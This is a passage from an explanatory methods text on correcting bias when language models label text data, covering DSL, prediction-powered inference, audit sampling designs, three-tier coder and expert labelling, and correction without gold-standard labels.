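
These values average 10% over all 10,000 comments, but a value of −9.5 means nothing as a label for one comment. The correction fixes totals and comparisons but doesn't change individual labels. It doesn't help a platform that wants to remove hateful comments or a team that wants to publish a labelled dataset. Both have to improve the individual labels.

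Prediction-powered inference (PPI), another method from 2023, uses the same idea. It calculates a result from the model's labels for the whole archive, then subtracts a "rectifier", the error those labels cause in the audit sample. For a simple share and a random audit, basic PPI is the same as the full correction above. A later version, PPI++, also tunes the weight given to the model's labels. In practice, DSL differs from PPI mainly in that it learns its prediction from the expert labels.

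### Correcting comparisons

To compare groups, researchers use the pseudo-outcome in their regression in place of the label. This corrects each group by its own error, which matters when the errors differ. In the earlier example, both groups of authors write hateful comments 10% of the time, but the model's labels give shares of 13.5% and 22.5%. Subtracting the model's average error of 8 points from both would give 5.5% and 14.5%, leaving the false nine-point difference intact. The audit sample shows that the model is 3.5 points too high for the first group and 12.5 for the second, and subtracting these errors gives 10% for both. With 250 audited comments per group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +4 points.

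An older correction can make such a comparison worse. It uses the model's overall error rates:

corrected share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Correcting both groups with the overall sensitivity of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.10 gives estimates of 4.4% and 15.6%, which increases the false difference from 9 points to 11. Yue and Vance found the same effect in the news comments, where this correction increased Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per reply level.

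The label may also be the explanatory variable, as in a study of whether hateful comments get more replies. A hateful comment that the model misses is then counted in the comparison group, which distorts both groups. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends measuring the errors separately for positive and negative labels, and hiding the outcome from the auditors, because someone who can see that a comment drew fifty angry replies may be quicker to call it hateful. In that paper's application, all of the bias came from the model's misses rather than its false positives.

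### Auditing more of the doubtful items

Sending doubtful items to people is a good way to find errors, but the resulting labels cannot correct a total on their own. Suppose the model is unsure about 2,000 of the 10,000 comments, and these contain 60% of its errors:

| | Comments | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Average gap between expert and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 2,000 | 60 | 540 | −24 points |
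| Confident | 8,000 | 40 | 360 | −4 points |

If experts label 500 of the doubtful comments and the researchers apply the gap between the model's and the experts' labels to the whole archive, the corrected share is 18% − 24%, or −6%. Having experts relabel all 2,000 doubtful comments is safer but still gives 13.2%, because the model's errors remain among the comments it labeled confidently. The DSL formula has no valid weight for those confident comments, because they have no chance of entering the audit.

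A random sample of the confident comments solves the problem. The researchers multiply each gap by that group's share of the archive:

18% + 0.2 × (−24) + 0.8 × (−4) = 18% − 8 = 10%

The sample of confident comments should not be too small, since it represents 80% of the archive. These are the standard errors of the full correction for different ways of dividing 500 expert labels:

| Doubtful comments audited | Confident comments audited | Standard error |
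|---|---|---|
| About 100 | About 400 (simple random sample) | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 300 | 1.2 points |
| 400 | 100 | 1.8 points |

Auditing somewhat more doubtful comments than a random sample would contain improves the estimate, but auditing mostly doubtful comments makes it worse. Baumann and colleagues found little difference between random samples and samples of low-confidence texts, possibly because the models' stated confidence poorly predicted their errors.

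### Using ordinary coders for most of the audit

The correction treats the audit labels as correct. If tired or poorly trained coders supply those labels, the coders' errors carry over into the corrected result. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, therefore use three tiers of labeling. The model labels every item, two ordinary coders label a random audit sample, and experts decide the labels for a random part of that sample.

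Suppose coders label 1,000 of the 10,000 comments and experts label 250 of those. The coders mark 13% of their comments as hateful, of which the model flags 18%. On the comments that the experts also label, the coders again mark 13% but the experts only 10%. Each tier corrects the one before it:

18% + (13% − 18%) + (10% − 13%) = 10%

Without the last term, the estimate would stay at the coders' 13%. The general formula has the same two corrections:

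Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (μ̂ᵢ − ĝᵢ) + (RᵢVᵢ / (πᵢρᵢ)) × (Aᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)

Aᵢ is the expert's label, and μ̂ᵢ is a prediction of it that can also use the coders' labels. Vᵢ is 1 if an expert labelled the item, and ρᵢ is the probability that an audited item goes to an expert. If 10% of items enter the audit and experts label a quarter of those, each expert correction gets a weight of 1/(0.10 × 0.25) = 40.

Chew and Williams tested this on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments, with a panel of crowd workers standing in for the experts. When they treated the coders' majority vote as the truth, the 95% intervals never contained the right value. Two coders often made the same mistake on hard items, so voting did not help. The three-tier version and a correction that used only the expert labels both gave intervals that contained the right value about 95% of the time.

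The three-tier version reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest simulation, 10% in a more realistic one and about 15% on the Wikipedia comments, compared with using only the expert labels. In the hardest simulation, with a weak model, unreliable coders and few expert labels, it reduced the error by only about 1%.

These gains may not justify hiring coders. In the easiest simulation, which had eight coder labels for each expert label, the method helped as much as adding 46% more expert labels. At that rate, hiring coders would save money only if each of their labels cost less than about a seventeenth as much as an expert's. The method makes more sense for a project that already has coders' labels or needs them for other reasons.

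Sending experts more of the items on which the coders disagree made the method somewhat more efficient in the simulations. But experts also need to see a random share of the items on which the coders agree, for the same reason that an audit must include confident model labels. Across the settings they tried, Chew and Williams found that auditing 10% to 20% of all items and sending 10% to 25% of those to experts worked well. Any bias in the experts' decisions remains in the result.

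### What correction costs

Corrected studies miss more real effects. Baumann and colleagues tested DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, which chooses items for human audit partly by the model's confidence. Both methods cut false positives sharply, but the rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than with an uncorrected mix of human and model labels.

Much of this loss occurs because the corrected interval accounts for the model's bias. The uncorrected estimate of 18% looked precise only because its interval ignored that bias. After the correction, most of the information comes from the expert labels. If experts label 100 items, split evenly between two groups, and the label applies to 10% of items, the difference estimated from their labels has a standard error of 6 percentage points. A study with so few expert labels will miss most differences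 of practical interest.

Researchers disagree about how much the model's labels add to the expert labels. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that involved a model. However, some of their datasets had fewer than 2,000 texts, so the human labels already covered more than half of the texts and left little for the model to add.

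Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found more favourable results. They compared DSL and PPI with expert labels alone on four datasets, using labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models. PPI always had a smaller average error than expert labels alone. DSL's error was usually smaller still, but on a misinformation dataset it was larger than that of both alternatives at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. They used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

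Small audits can also give intervals that are too narrow. In simulated audits by Yue and Vance, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the right value only 55% of the time in the worst case, and those from DSL 79%. Some of the questions depended heavily on comments in short threads, which a small random sample rarely includes. Yue and Vance therefore propose Threadsafe, which gives the most influential comments a higher, known chance of selection. Its intervals were reliable with 250 or more labels, and at 1,000 to 8,000 labels they were a quarter narrower than DSL's.

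A cheaper improvement is to keep the model's probability for each category. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for these probabilities and compared corrections that used them with corrections that used only the most likely category. The table shows the typical error of the regression results, in percentage points, on two of their three datasets. Each range covers the three models.

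| Method | Hate speech, 300 human-labelled comments | Protest reports, 450 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Model labels, no correction | 3.3 to 5.5 | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Full correction, labels | 5.7 to 6.3 | 5.2 to 5.4 |
| Full correction, probabilities | 4.8 to 5.8 | 4.4 to 4.5 |
| Fitted correction (DSL), labels | 4.8 to 4.9 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Fitted correction (DSL), probabilities | 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.1 to 4.3 |

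Across all three datasets, using probabilities reduced the error of the full correction by 3.4% to 20.8% and that of DSL by 0.6% to 4.1%. Probabilities help because a comment to which the model assigns a 55% chance of being hateful should count for less than one at 99%. The gain is smaller with DSL because it already uses the expert labels to estimate how much weight to give a flag.

As in the worked example, the fitted correction did better than human labels alone, but the full correction with plain labels did not. The uncorrected model labels did best on the protest reports. Correction replaces a bias of unknown size with random error of known size, and with a few hundred expert labels the random error can be larger than the bias. But researchers need expert labels to find out which is larger, and an interval computed from uncorrected labels would not reveal a large bias.

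Researchers still need to choose the model and prompt before seeing the results because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, correction does not stop anyone from trying many versions and reporting the best one. But corrected versions all estimate the same true value, so researchers have less to gain from choosing among them than among uncorrected ones. The expert labels from a replacement test can also serve as the audit, provided they come from a random sample of the archive and nobody used them to revise the prompt.

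### Correcting without reference labels

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, August 2026) proposes a correction that needs no expert labels. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it uses the agreements among three or more models to estimate how often each one errs. It then corrects the regression with these error rates.

The new method relaxes Dawid and Skene's assumption of independent errors. It requires the models' errors to be independent only among items with the same true label and similar observed features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical representation of the text's content. It therefore allows for all the models doing badly on long or sarcastic comments, as long as those features capture what makes the comments hard.

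Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and giving each one randomly chosen prompts, so that the models' errors have less in common. With more than three models, researchers can also test whether the labels fit the assumption. In Egami and Shin's own validation, the method worked well even when the assumption held only approximately.

The assumption is still hard to accept for LLMs. If every model labels symptoms as a diagnosis, their labels will agree, and the method will estimate how common diagnoses are under the models' shared definition instead of the experts'. A statistical test that uses only the models' labels can miss this error. The bias with "you" is a real example of a shared error, which all seven LLMs that Yue and Vance tested had.

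Egami and Shin present their method as a complement to DSL and PPI, which make no assumptions about the models' errors but require trustworthy expert labels. Their method suits projects that cannot get such labels, for example because no suitable expert is available. The paper also describes how to combine the two approaches when researchers can get some expert labels.
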